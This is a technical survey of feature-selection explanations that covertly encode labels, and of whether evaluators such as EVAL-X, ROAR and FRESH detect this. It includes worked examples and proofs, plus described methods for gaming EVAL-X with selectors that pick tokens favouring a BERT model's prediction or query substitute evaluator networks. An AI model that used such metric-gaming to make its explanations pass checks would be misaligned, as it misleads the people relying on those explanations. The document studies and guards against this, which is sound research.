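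In marginal encoding, the explanation omits a control-flow feature, as in the switch example and the choice between a cardiac image and a chest X-ray. Puli and colleagues also built an image example, in which a patch of colour determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower of two animal photographs. The explainer reveals the correct photograph but not the colour. If it reveals a dog in the upper position, a reader who knows why that photograph was chosen can predict the label better than a reader who doesn't.

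Leaving out a control-flow feature is not always encoding. If the cardiac image showed with certainty whether troponin was abnormal, the image's value would determine the selection, and omitting troponin would hide no information. The formal version of marginal encoding rules this case out by assuming that the revealed features do not determine the hidden control-flow feature. It also assumes that the revealed features predict the label differently depending on the control-flow feature's value.

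To check that all three types of encoding meet the conditions of Lemma 1, Puli and colleagues simulated the switch example with two additional noise bits. They used decision trees to predict from a subset's values whether the explainer had selected it. The trees were right only 51% to 61% of the time, so the values did not determine the selection. The selection also changed the label's distribution in all three cases, and the change, measured by KL divergence, was more than four times as large for position-based encoding as for the other two.

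Some selectors meet the definition without fitting neatly into any of the three types. Ellinson and colleagues describe an ice-cream seller who makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector could reveal the temperature on cool days and nothing on hot ones. The temperature doesn't control any other feature's relevance, and the selector reveals it on some days. But an empty explanation implies that the day was hot and the seller made sales, whereas someone who knew nothing about the selector could only guess from how common hot days are.

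### Attention maps can encode too

Encoding can arise without a separately trained selector. Many neural networks use attention, a mechanism that computes a weight for each part of the input and combines the parts according to these weights. The network computes the weights from the whole input, just as a selector computes a mask, yet people often read them as showing which parts mattered for the prediction.

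In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) show that attention weights can carry the label in practice. They added the same four filler tokens, the letters A to D, to every film review and trained sentiment classifiers that could attend only to these fillers and the review's first five tokens. Because the fillers never varied, their values contained no information about sentiment. When the classifier summed the weighted tokens, A received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, while B, C and D together received 0.3% in positive reviews and 93.4% in negative ones. These figures are averages over ten runs, measured on the training data. Keeping only the token with the most attention would therefore give something close to a position-based code.

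The pattern was weaker, but the difference was still large, when a recurrent network that accounted for word order replaced the sum. The fillers received 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones. Bai and colleagues compare the problem to a medical study without random assignment, because the rest of the network receives each input only with the weight that the attention layer assigned to it. One of their remedies is to train the rest of the network on random attention weights, freeze it, and then train the attention layer. REAL-X relies on the same idea.

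Puli and colleagues constructed an attention model that encodes by omitting a control-flow feature. Their published example has a flaw. The selected coordinate is nonzero only when the label depends on it, so its value already settles the selection and the first condition of Lemma 1 fails. The printed weight matrix also doesn't produce the attention they describe. However, the idea works on the switch example. Let the attention weights be

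$$(w_a, w_b, w_c) = \text{softmax}\big(\kappa c,\; \kappa(1-c),\; 0\big),$$

where softmax turns the three scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and a larger $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on the highest score. The model then computes $z = w_a a + w_b b + w_c c$ and outputs $\sigma\big(\ln 9 \cdot (2z - 1)\big)$ as the probability of label 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

As $\kappa$ grows, all the weight moves to $a$ if $c = 1$ and to $b$ if $c = 0$. So $z$ approaches the bit that the label follows, and the output approaches 0.9 if that bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The model's predictions are as good as possible, and its attention map highlights exactly what the encoding selector in the table reveals. The map omits $c$ without any penalty on revealed features, because the model uses $c$ to set the attention weights and the map shows only where the weight goes. The construction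 proves that an optimal model can have such a map, but training could also produce an equally accurate model whose map includes $c$.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, published a stricter pair of definitions in the same year. A selector has no label leakage if every explanation it can produce satisfies

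$$F(y \mid x_S = a) = F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1).$$

This is equivalent to the absence of encoding, except possibly on events of probability zero. $F(y \mid x_S = a)$ is a weighted average of the label distributions for $E_S = 1$ and $E_S = 0$, so if it equals one of them, it equals the other as well, and the label is independent of the selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues allow selectors that draw masks at random, as INVASE and REAL-X do in training, while Puli and colleagues define an explainer as a fixed function from inputs to masks. Puli and colleagues also use "label leakage" differently, to refer to explanations produced with access to the observed label.

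Feature leakage is the stricter part. Let $x_{\bar S}$ be the values of the features that the explanation hides. A selector has no feature leakage if

$$F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S = a) = F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1),$$

so that knowing the selection does not help anyone guess the hidden values.

Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two independent fair bits whose sum is the label. The selector reveals the first bit for the input (1, 1), the second bit for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). It hides 62.5% of the values, but each of the four inputs produces a different explanation. Anyone who knows the selector's rule can therefore always recover both bits and the label. To someone who doesn't know the rule, a first bit of 1 would leave the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2.

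The two requirements together are equivalent to a condition on the selector's behaviour: the probability of selecting a subset may depend only on the values in that subset. Bayes' rule shows why this rules out feature leakage:

$$F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S, E_S = 1) = F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\,\frac{P(E_S = 1 \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})}{P(E_S = 1 \mid x_S)}.$$

The selection leaves the distribution of the hidden values unchanged exactly when the fraction equals 1, that is, when the hidden values do not affect the probability of the selection. The same argument applies to label leakage, with $y$ in place of $x_{\bar S}$. For a selector that takes only the input, preventing feature leakage also prevents label leakage, because the selection can depend on the label only through the features.

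A single pair of inputs can prove that a selector leaks. In the switch example, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both have $a = 1$, but the encoding selector reveals $a$ alone for one and $b$ alone for the other. Proving that a selector does not leak is harder because it requires ruling out every such pair.

The condition is restrictive when explanations are small. Suppose a selector must reveal exactly one bit of the switch example. The probability of revealing $a$ may depend only on $a$, and likewise for $b$ and $c$, and the three probabilities must add up to 1 for all eight inputs. If changing $a$ alone changed the probability of revealing $a$, the other two probabilities would stay the same and the total would no longer be 1. So the probability of revealing $a$ must be constant, and by the same reasoning so must the other two. The selector can therefore only choose the bit at random,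 with probabilities that don't depend on the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove this for any one-feature selector when every combination of feature values is possible, and they accept it as an unintuitive but unavoidable consequence of selecting without leakage.

### Leaking a feature without encoding the label

A selector can leak a feature without encoding the label when its selection depends on a hidden feature unrelated to the label. For example, the switch example can be extended with a fourth fair bit $d$, independent of everything else, and a selector that reveals $a$ if $d = 1$ and $b$ if $d = 0$. Given $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 whether or not the selector chose $a$. The revealed value does not determine the selection, but the selection adds no information about the label, so this selector does not encode. It does leak a feature, because the mask reveals $d$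 exactly. Puli and colleagues use a similar example, where the sign of a noise variable determines the selection, to show why Lemma 1 needs its condition about added information.

The weaker definition seems right for judging whether an explanation predicts the label through its values. A selector that flipped its own coin to choose between $a$ and $b$ would satisfy both definitions. If it used the noise bit $d$ instead of the coin, a reader could infer the same things about the label, but the selector would leak under the stronger definition. Oosterhuis and colleagues object that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated. The noise bit shows that this claim is too strong, because leaked information about a feature leaks the label only if it adds to what the revealed values already show about the label.

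Their other, better argument is that selecting features is meant to exclude the rest, and a selection that reveals hidden values hasn't excluded them. This can matter even when the explainer does not encode. In the switch example, a selector could reveal $c$ if $a = b$ and nothing if $a \neq b$. The label is 1 with probability 0.5 in either case, for either value of $c$, so the selector does not encode. But its mask shows whether $a$ and $b$ are equal, and both bits matter for the label. If a reader already knows from another source that $a = 1$, the probability of label 1 is 0.7. An empty explanation then implies that $b = 0$, which lowers the probability to 0.5. This situation is plausible because doctors who read explanations usually have the rest of the patient's record.

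The stricter condition also holds for every label at once. If the selection carries no information about the hidden features, it cannot encode any outcome that depends on the input, whereas a selector that does not encode one diagnosis may well encode another. The stricter condition is also more practical for designing explainers, because it concerns only how the selector uses its input, so a designer can build it in without knowing how the label is distributed. The definition of Puli and colleagues is easier to use for evaluating existing selections, because it requires measuring information about one label instead of about every hidden feature.

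Researchers sometimes use "leakage" in yet another sense, which explains why two papers seem to disagree about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues list it as avoiding information leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks. For Ellinson and colleagues, leakage means that the predictor exploits the pattern of hidden features, which REAL-X's predictor cannot learn to do because it is trained on random masks. Oosterhuis and colleagues are concerned with the selector. REAL-X's selector still receives the whole input, and nothing in its training stops it from using $c$ to choose between $a$ and $b$ while keeping $c$ hidden.

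## What EVAL-X guarantees, and how a size limit removes the guarantee

Training pushes REAL-X's selector to hide $c$ only if hiding it raises the selector's score, which is the EVAL-X log-likelihood minus a penalty for each revealed feature. In 2023, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* suggested that people could game EVAL-X by optimizing it directly. Puli and colleagues showed mathematically that this is possible when the explainer may reveal only a few features, but not when it may reveal as many as it needs.

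### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues set two standards for an evaluator. It detects encoding weakly if only non-encoding explainers can reach its highest possible score. It detects encoding strongly if it scores every non-encoding explainer strictly higher than every encoding one.

Strong detection implies weak detection. The explainer that reveals every feature never encodes, so under strong detection an encoding explainer can never have the top score. The reverse does not hold, because weak detection concerns only the top score. Even an evaluator that gives 1 to explainers that always reveal every feature, and 0 to all others, satisfies weak detection. Under weak detection, an explainer that maximizes the score will not encode, but the scores do not help compare two explainers that both fall short of the maximum.

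Strong detection requires an evaluator to rank an explainer that always reveals hair colour above one that reveals the right scan for every chest-pain patient and omits only troponin. A doctor who wants to know which scan to look at would prefer the second explainer, but it is more likely to mislead a researcher who wants to know what the prediction depends on, because its explanations make troponin look irrelevant. Strong detection is therefore a standard for catching encoding, and an evaluator that meets it need not rank explanations by how useful they are.

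### Why the best possible score rules out encoding

Suppose the EVAL-X network has reached its optimum, so that it outputs $F(y \mid x_S)$ exactly for every subset. If $S$ is the subset that the explainer selects for $x$, the explainer's score is

$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log F(y \mid x_S)\big].$$

Revealing the whole input gives $\mathbb{E}[\log F(y \mid x)]$, which is minus the uncertainty about the label that remains when every feature is known. In the switch example this is −0.325 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Any other selection falls short of it by

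$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,F(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)\Big],$$

the average KL divergence between the label distribution given the whole input and the one given only the revealed values. The same identity explained why training on random masks works, except that there the imperfect prediction came from a half-trained network and here it comes from the missing features.

A KL divergence is never negative, so no selection can score higher than the whole input. A selection can equal that score only if the divergence is zero for essentially every input, which means that whenever the explainer selects $S$, the values in $S$ must predict the label exactly as the whole input does.

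The rest of the proof is short. Consider all the inputs that share the revealed values $a$ and for which the explainer selects $S$. Their hidden features may differ, but each of them has the label distribution $F(y \mid x_S = a)$, so the group as a whole has it too:

$$F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1) = F(y \mid x_S = a).$$

This is Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for no label leakage, which amounts to the same thing as not encoding.

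In the switch example, a selector that reveals $c$ and the relevant bit reaches the maximum score of −0.325. A second selector also reveals $b$ whenever $c = 1$ and $b = 1$. Among inputs with $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, its mask includes $b$ only when $b = 1$, but the label is 1 with probability 0.9 either way. This selector also reaches the maximum and does not encode. Its mask still leaks the value of $b$, since anyone who sees only $a$ and $c$ can conclude that $b = 0$. The theorem therefore rules out encoding at the maximum, but not the feature leakage that Oosterhuis and colleagues want to exclude.

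The shortfall is largest for the crudest codes. If an explainer signals the class through which uninformative pixel it reveals, then $F(y \mid x_S) = F(y)$, and the score is minus the entropy of the label, however perfectly the choice of pixel tracks the class. This is −0.693 for two equally common classes and −2.303 for ten, the same score as an empty mask. An explainer that doesn't encode can never score lower, because its revealed values predict the label exactly as well as its full explanations do, and an explanation cannot, on average, leave a reader more uncertain than no explanation. A code of this kind can therefore at best tie with a useless selection that doesn't encode, such as always revealing $c$.

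### One feature at a time

Explanations are meant to be short, and people often limit their length, as L2X does. Puli and colleagues therefore asked what happens to EVAL-X when an explainer may reveal only one feature. For the switch example, the table compares three one-feature selections with the whole input.

| Selection | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score (nats) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | No | −0.325 | 0 |
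| Only the bit that the label follows | Yes | −0.441 | 0.116 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.611 | 0.286 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.693 | 0.368 |

The encoding selection scores higher than both honest selections of the same size, so EVAL-X does not detect encoding strongly. Puli and colleagues' formal proof compares the encoding selection with "always $c$", which is easy to beat because $c$ alone doesn't predict the label at all. But the encoding selection also scores 0.17 nats higher than "always $a$".

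Encoding raises the evaluator's score even though the evaluator cannot read the mask. Given a single revealed bit, $a$ or $b$, the evaluator always assigns probability 0.7 to the label that matches it. If the explainer always reveals $a$, the label matches 70% of the time, and the score is $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx -0.611$. If the explainer uses $c$ to pick the bit, the evaluator makes the same predictions, but the label now matches 90% of the time, and the score is $0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 \approx -0.441$. Training on random masks keeps the evaluator from learning the code, but the explainer can still use a hidden feature to reveal each value only when it is likely to match the label.

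No selection of one feature scores higher. When $c = 1$, revealing $a$ scores −0.441 on average and revealing $c$ scores −0.693. Revealing $b$ scores −0.441 if it equals $a$ and −1.119 if it doesn't. When $c = 0$, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. The bit that the label follows is therefore the best choice for every input, though the other bit ties with it when $a = b$.

Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding selection is optimal. Other selections tie with it, but they all encode too. Any selector that scores −0.441 always reveals a bit that equals the likelier label, so the label matches the bit with probability 0.9 given the explanation but only 0.7 given the bit's value. A selector that doesn't encode can score at most −0.611, because its explanations predict the label no better than the values in them, and no single value predicts the label with more than 70% reliability. With a limit of one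 feature, maximizing EVAL-X on this problem therefore always produces an encoding explainer.

Puli and colleagues also applied the REAL-X objective with a one-feature limit to simulated data of this kind, with two noise features added. They searched the possible subsets directly instead of training a selector network, so poor training cannot explain the result. The selected subsets matched the encoding selection on at least 80% of inputs. Ties probably account for some of the mismatches.

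### A penalty can do the same as a limit

The penalty $\lambda$ per revealed feature, which REAL-X normally uses instead of a fixed limit, can remove the guarantee as well. In the switch example, revealing $c$ and the relevant bit earns $-0.325 - 2\lambda$, revealing only the bit earns $-0.441 - \lambda$, and revealing nothing earns −0.693. The best selection depends on the price:

- Below $\lambda \approx 0.116$, it pays to reveal two features, and the optimum does not encode.
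- Between about 0.116 and 0.252, every optimal selection reveals one bit and encodes.
- Above 0.252, it is best to reveal nothing.

Revealing $c$ as well improves the score by 0.116 nats, so the selector drops it as soon as it costs more than that.

This helps to reconcile two findings about REAL-X that appear to conflict. On Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for every input, while Puli and colleagues found that it left that feature out of its explanations. Jethani and colleagues had tried seven penalties between 0.05 and 0.25 and chosen the one that gave the highest accuracy. For REAL-X this was 0.05 on two datasets and 0.1 on the third, and these penalties were evidently low enough for it to select the control-flow feature. Their data have different thresholds from the switch example, so the numbers can't be compared directly. For digits and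 X-rays, though, they accepted a loss of up to 5% in accuracy to get shorter explanations, which can lead REAL-X to leave out a control-flow feature.

A size limit preserves the guarantee if, for every input, some subset within the limit predicts the label as well as the whole input. The maximum under the limit then equals the maximum without it, so the theorem still applies. Two features are enough in the switch example, but half the inputs in the first eleven-feature synthetic dataset need five. On real data, nobody knows in advance how many features are needed, and the number may well be too large for a readable explanation.

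The theorem gives no assurance about selections that score below the maximum, and the published results suggest that selections on real data do score below it. On the chest X-rays, REAL-X's eACC was almost eight points below the accuracy of a network that saw the full images. Accuracy is not the log score, and the EVAL-X network was not exact, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that the selections came near the maximum.

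### Scores just below the maximum

Even a score very close to the best one doesn't exclude encoding. Add to the switch example a noise feature $d$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. Let the selector reveal the whole input when $d \geq \varepsilon$, and apply the encoding rule when $d < \varepsilon$. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs lose anything, and each of those loses 0.116 nats on average, so the score is

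$$-0.325 - 0.116\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the selector still encodes for 1% of inputs, but the loss is only 0.0012 nats. This would be easy to miss in practice, because a test on 10,000 inputs estimates the score with a standard error of about 0.007 nats, roughly six times the loss. Comparing the selection with the whole input case by case, on the same data, would remove much of this noise, but it would reveal the loss only if the evaluator's own errors were smaller than the loss.

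A high score does limit the total amount of encoding. Averaging label distributions over hidden features can only bring them closer to $F(y \mid x_S)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x_S, E_S = 1)\,\|\,F(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)\Big] \;\leq\; \text{shortfall}.$$

The left-hand side measures how much, on average, the fact of selection changes the prediction. If the shortfall is 0.001 nats, this average is at most 0.001 nats. In the example with $d$, the two sides are equal.

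How reassuring this is depends on which patients the encoding affects. If $d$ is a random number, each patient has the same 1% chance of getting a misleading explanation. But $d$ could indicate which clinic a patient attends. Every explanation at one small clinic might then omit the control-flow feature, with the same tiny effect on the overall score. Scoring such groups separately would expose the problem, if someone knew which groups to check.

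### ROAR and its variants

EVAL-X at least guarantees that no encoding explanation can reach its maximum score. Puli and colleagues prove that two other tests, ROAR and FRESH, lack this guarantee. Both train a new network on data that the explainer's selections have altered.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR to fix a fault in earlier deletion tests. Those tests blanked out the pixels ranked as important and measured how far a trained classifier's accuracy fell, but the classifier had never seen blanked images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were blanked at random, yet a network retrained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. ROAR therefore replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, retrains from scratch,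 and counts a steeper fall in accuracy as a better result for the attribution method. Researchers still use ROAR, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which criticizes it for a bias connected with blurriness, cites applications as recent as 2025.

The retrained network therefore sees the features that the explainer did not select, although Jethani and colleagues describe ROAR as showing it the selected ones. In the original ROAR, a code in the pattern of blanks keeps accuracy high, which counts against the explainer rather than in its favour.

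It can also count against a sensible explanation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the new network reads the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the explanation gets a bad score. Writing $x'$ for the blanked input and $I$ for mutual information, they split what the network can learn into three parts:

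$$I(x';y) = I(x';y \mid s) + I(s;y) - I(s;y \mid x').$$

The first part, the information in the remaining values, is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero whenever the blanks are visible, because the mask then adds no information beyond $x'$. Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy estimates so that the mask is hard to recover, and it needs no retraining. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on random masks instead of retraining it on the explainer's selections.

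Puli and colleagues' proof shows that ROAR has a different weakness, which better filling cannot repair. Suppose the explainer reveals only the bit that the label follows. If $c = 1$, ROAR blanks $a$ and leaves $b$ and $c$, but $b$ is irrelevant when $c = 1$. If $c = 0$, it leaves $a$ and $c$, and $a$ is irrelevant. The pattern of blanks only repeats the value of $c$, which doesn't help predict the label on its own. The label is therefore 1 with probability 0.5 whatever remains, and no network can do better than guessing. ROAR gives this encoding selection its best possible score, the same as it gives for revealing everything. All three terms in the decomposition are zero here, so the mask contains no information for ROAD to conceal.

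ROAR can even score the encoding explanation higher. Suppose two explainers rank the three features, and the test removes only each explainer's top feature. If the first explainer puts the relevant bit on top, accuracy falls to 50%. If the second puts $c$ on top, $a$ and $b$ remain. They predict the label with 90% accuracy when they agree and 50% when they don't, which gives 70% overall. ROAR therefore scores the first explainer higher, although its top feature depends on $c$ and is never $c$ itself. A control-flow feature matters only in combination with the features it switches between, so once the relevant one is removed, testing the remaining features cannot show the control-flow feature's importance.

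### What FRESH actually measures

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) present FRESH as a three-stage method for building a text classifier. First, a network learns the task from full documents and supplies an importance score for every word, for example from its attention weights. An extractor then uses the scores to cut out a snippet, typically 10% to 30% of the text. Finally, a separate classifier learns to predict the label from the snippets alone. The better it predicts from the selected text, the better the result. Puli and colleagues' description of FRESH doesn't match the original paper. They describe it as a close relative of ROAR that deletes the selected features instead of blanking them, then predicts the label from the rest.

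The claim that FRESH fails to detect encoding still holds after the correction, but it needs a different proof. In the switch example, suppose the final classifier receives only the bit that the label follows. The label matches this bit 90% of the time, and the classifier learns this rate from its training data because it never receives the bit when the label follows the other one. Its log-likelihood is −0.325, the same as with the whole input, even without information about whether the bit was $a$ or $b$. The table gives the best log-likelihood that a new network can reach under each arrangement.

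| Selection | Network trained on the selected features (FRESH) | Network trained on the rest (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Only the bit that the label follows | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Always $a$ | −0.611 | −0.509 |
| Always $c$ | −0.693 | −0.509 |

Higher values are better in the FRESH column, and lower values are better in the ROAR column. The encoding selection ties with the whole input for first place in both. EVAL-X separates the encoding selection from the whole input by 0.116 nats, because its network was also trained on each bit in cases where the label followed the other bit.

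FRESH is less likely than L2X or INVASE to produce an outright code, because its extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier and the two cannot develop one jointly. Jain and colleagues also tested the snippets on people who had not been trained on them. Readers identified the sentiment of film reviews 92% of the time from FRESH's continuous snippets, 84% from random snippets of the same length, and 99% from passages chosen by human annotators. On a reading-comprehension task, the figures were 69% for FRESH's snippets and 65% for random ones, which is much weaker evidence that the selected text was itself informative.

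Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the final classifier uses only the snippet. However, the first network reads the whole document before the extractor chooses the snippet, and they acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain that choice.

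## Selecting only the features that support the predicted label

EVAL-X detects selectors that signal the label through irrelevant features. Prediction-based encoding is harder to detect because the selector predicts the label from the whole input, then reveals only features that are associated with that label. If a film review mixes praise and complaints, the selector reveals "superb" when it predicts a positive label and "tedious" when it predicts a negative one. Both words are informative, so even an exact evaluator will favour the label the selector predicted.

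### Passing EVAL-X with well-chosen words

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (final version 2024), Hsia and colleagues built two selectors of this kind. The first half of the paper criticizes two older metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are computed by running the explained model itself on parts of the text. They wrapped the model in a detector that recognizes whether the input is a full text, a selection or a remainder, and then reports full confidence or none, depending on which improves the score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's performance on full reviews. The wrapper cannot alter EVAL-X's evaluator, which is a separate network, so they had to change the selections instead.

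They ran the older metrics on five text datasets but EVAL-X on only one, Movies, which has 1,600 film reviews for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The model being explained was a fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, which classified 92.5% of the test reviews correctly.

The first selector takes the model's predicted label $\hat y$ and computes a likelihood ratio for every token (a word or part of a word) in the review:

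$$\frac{\text{frequency of the token in training reviews labelled } \hat y}{\text{frequency of the token in the other training reviews}}.$$

The selector reveals the $k$ tokens with the highest ratios. It uses only $\hat y$ from the model, so the tokens cannot show how the model reached its prediction. Hsia and colleagues consider the selection an encoding for this reason. Their criterion is looser than conditional dependence because it concerns how the selector works, not what information the selection adds to the revealed values.

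The second selector queries the evaluator. Anyone who has the EVAL-X network can search a review for a single token that makes the network output $\hat y$, and reveal only that token. If every review contains such a token, eACC equals the model's accuracy by construction. Someone without access to the network can train substitutes, because the training procedure is public and simple. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes with different random seeds, chose tokens by majority vote, and scored the result with a fifth network.

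Their "encoding cutoff" is the 10% drop mentioned earlier, so a selector with a smaller drop counts as undetected. They don't say whether 10% means ten percentage points, which would put the accuracy cutoff at 82.5%, or a tenth of 92.5%, which would put it at 83.25%.

| Tokens revealed | eACC, likelihood ratio | eACC, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 77.6% | – |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
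| 20 | 89.4% | – |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 70 | – | 87.5% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

With the likelihood ratio, the selector barely passes at ten tokens under either interpretation of the cutoff. The 83.7% is an average over five training runs of the evaluator, with a spread of 5.4 points, so some of those evaluators would probably have failed it. The selector passes comfortably with 20 or more tokens. It fails with one or five, perhaps because the highest ratios belong to rare words that the evaluator has learned little about.

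The majority vote gave less regular results. Hsia and colleagues report that it escapes detection with 50 or more tokens, but at 50 it passes only if the cutoff is read as percentage points. Their appendix also shows, without discussion, that a single token reached an eACC of 84.0%, against an accuracy of 89.0% for the prediction it encoded. That is above the cutoff on either reading. With one substitute network instead of four, the average eACC was between 81% and 83%, but it varied by 10 to 13 points from run to run. The attack can therefore work without access to the evaluator, but not reliably.

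### What follows for EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the EVAL-X metrics are not suitable as benchmarks. Benchmarks are meant to be optimized, so they don't regard optimizing a metric as cheating. But while lowering the error on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, trying to raise eACC can produce a list of words that go with the prediction. They don't rule out a better measure, and note that privacy researchers tried and rejected several definitions before settling on differential privacy.

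Puli and colleagues replied with their theorem that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. The theorem concerns the log-likelihood, while the experiments on Movies used eACC and eAUROC and included no log-likelihoods, so the two papers' results can both be correct.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to report the log score, but it does not justify using eACC. Even with the log score, it would not fully cover the Movies selectors, because they reveal a fixed number of tokens and the guarantee can fail under a size limit.

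### Why accuracy misses what the log score catches

An exact evaluator attains the highest possible eACC whenever the revealed values favour the same label as the whole input, by any margin. In the switch example, revealing only the bit that the label follows therefore gives an eACC of 90%, the same maximum as revealing the whole input. Since that selection encodes, EVAL-X with accuracy does not even weakly detect encoding, and neither does EVAL-X with AUROC.

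Puli and colleagues confirm this in an appendix with two simulations built like the switch example, one using coin flips and the other normally distributed values. In both, several encoding selections matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC, including the prediction-based selection and the one REAL-X produced when limited to one feature.

In their experiment with a colour patch and two animal photographs, the log score did rank the best selection above the prediction-based one. Revealing the colour and the right photograph scored −0.34, while revealing the single patch that best matched the prediction from the whole image scored −0.41. But always revealing the same photograph, which does not encode the label, scored −0.61, lower than the prediction-based selection.

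eACC still exposes cruder codes, such as the one-pixel explanations of MNIST. But a high eACC shows only that the revealed values favour the right label, and not whether they favour it as strongly as the whole input does.

### Nine clues

The switch example has too few features to show how much a one-sided selection can exaggerate the evidence for a label. Suppose instead that there are two equally common labels and nine clues. Given the label, each clue independently points to it with probability 0.7. Each clue therefore multiplies the odds of the label it supports by 7/3, and two clues that support opposite labels cancel out.

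Take an input with five clues for a label and four against. Four pairs cancel, the odds are 7/3, and the correct probability is 70%. A selector that reveals all five supporting clues and hides the rest gives the exact evaluator odds of

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^5 \approx 69.2,$$

which is a probability of 98.6%. That figure is correct for what the evaluator receives. Among all inputs in which those five clues agree, the label matches them 98.6% of the time, since the other four clues usually lean the same way. The selector reveals exactly these five only when the other four all disagree.

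Accuracy ignores the difference between 70% and 98.6%, because both lead to the same prediction. The log score doesn't. The label turns out to be the other one 30% of the time, and the evaluator has then given it a probability of only 1.4%. The expected score for this input is

$$0.7\ln 0.986 + 0.3 \ln 0.014 \approx -1.29,$$

compared with −0.61 for all nine clues and −0.69 for an empty selection. Under the log score, the five supporting clues are worse than no explanation.

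This selection encodes information about the label, but unlike in the codes described so far, knowing the selector's rule makes a reader less confident. Such a reader would see five clues, infer that the other four count against the predicted label, and lower its probability from 98.6% to 70%.

Suppose that the selector reveals only one supporting clue for this input. The odds are then 7/3 and the probability is 70%, the same as for the whole input. The selector can make the evaluator match the whole-input probability for every input by revealing as many supporting clues as the majority's margin, which is one if the clues split five to four, three if they split six to three, and so on up to nine. The table gives the averages over all inputs for an exact evaluator.

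| What the selector reveals | Does it encode? | eACC | EVAL-X log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine clues | No | 90.1% | −0.248 |
| Supporting clues, as many as the margin | No | 90.1% | −0.248 |
| One supporting clue | Yes | 90.1% | −0.440 |
| Every supporting clue | Yes | 90.1% | −0.450 |
| Always the first clue | No | 70.0% | −0.611 |

The first four selections have the same eACC. Revealing every supporting clue also gives the same eAUROC as revealing all nine, because exaggeration doesn't change the order of the inputs.

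The selection in the second row has the best possible log score, so by Puli and colleagues' theorem it does not encode. It also never reveals a clue against the predicted label. Revealing all nine clues gives the same log score, but training may well find this selection instead. No smaller selection gives the correct probability, so an explainer that maximizes the log score minus a small penalty per feature, as REAL-X does, will prefer it to revealing all nine.

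Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. The probability is correct, which is enough for someone who needs only that. But a doctor who sees one finding in favour of a diagnosis will not learn that four others count against it. If one of those four is in the patient's record, the doctor may weigh it against the revealed finding and arrive at 50%, although it was already included in the correct figure of 70%. The selection leaks features in Oosterhuis and colleagues' sense because it depends on the values it hides, and EVAL-X does not test for that.

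### Attributions computed for one class

One-sided selection can happen even when no one is trying to game a metric. Many standard attribution methods compute how much each feature of an input raised or lowered the score of a chosen class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent. They include LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to mark regions of an image. A user who keeps only the highest-scoring features will tend to keep those that support the chosen class, much as the likelihood-ratio selector does.

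The effect is worst when the user explains the observed label. The proof that no selection can score higher than the whole input assumes that the selector uses only the input. A selector that also uses the observed label can score higher. In the nine-clue example, suppose a selector reveals every clue that agrees with the observed label and hides the rest, even when most of the clues are wrong. Its average log score is about −0.01, compared with −0.248 for all nine clues together.

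Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that selecting only the features that support the predicted label can make that label appear more likely than the full input does. For example, a full hospital discharge note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but if the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. They tested for this effect in three clinical datasets: electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina, and discharge summaries. They revealed the top-ranked features in growing proportions and scored each selection by the log-likelihood of a network trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X. On all three datasets, partial inputs selected by many of the seven class-dependent methods scored higher than the full input.

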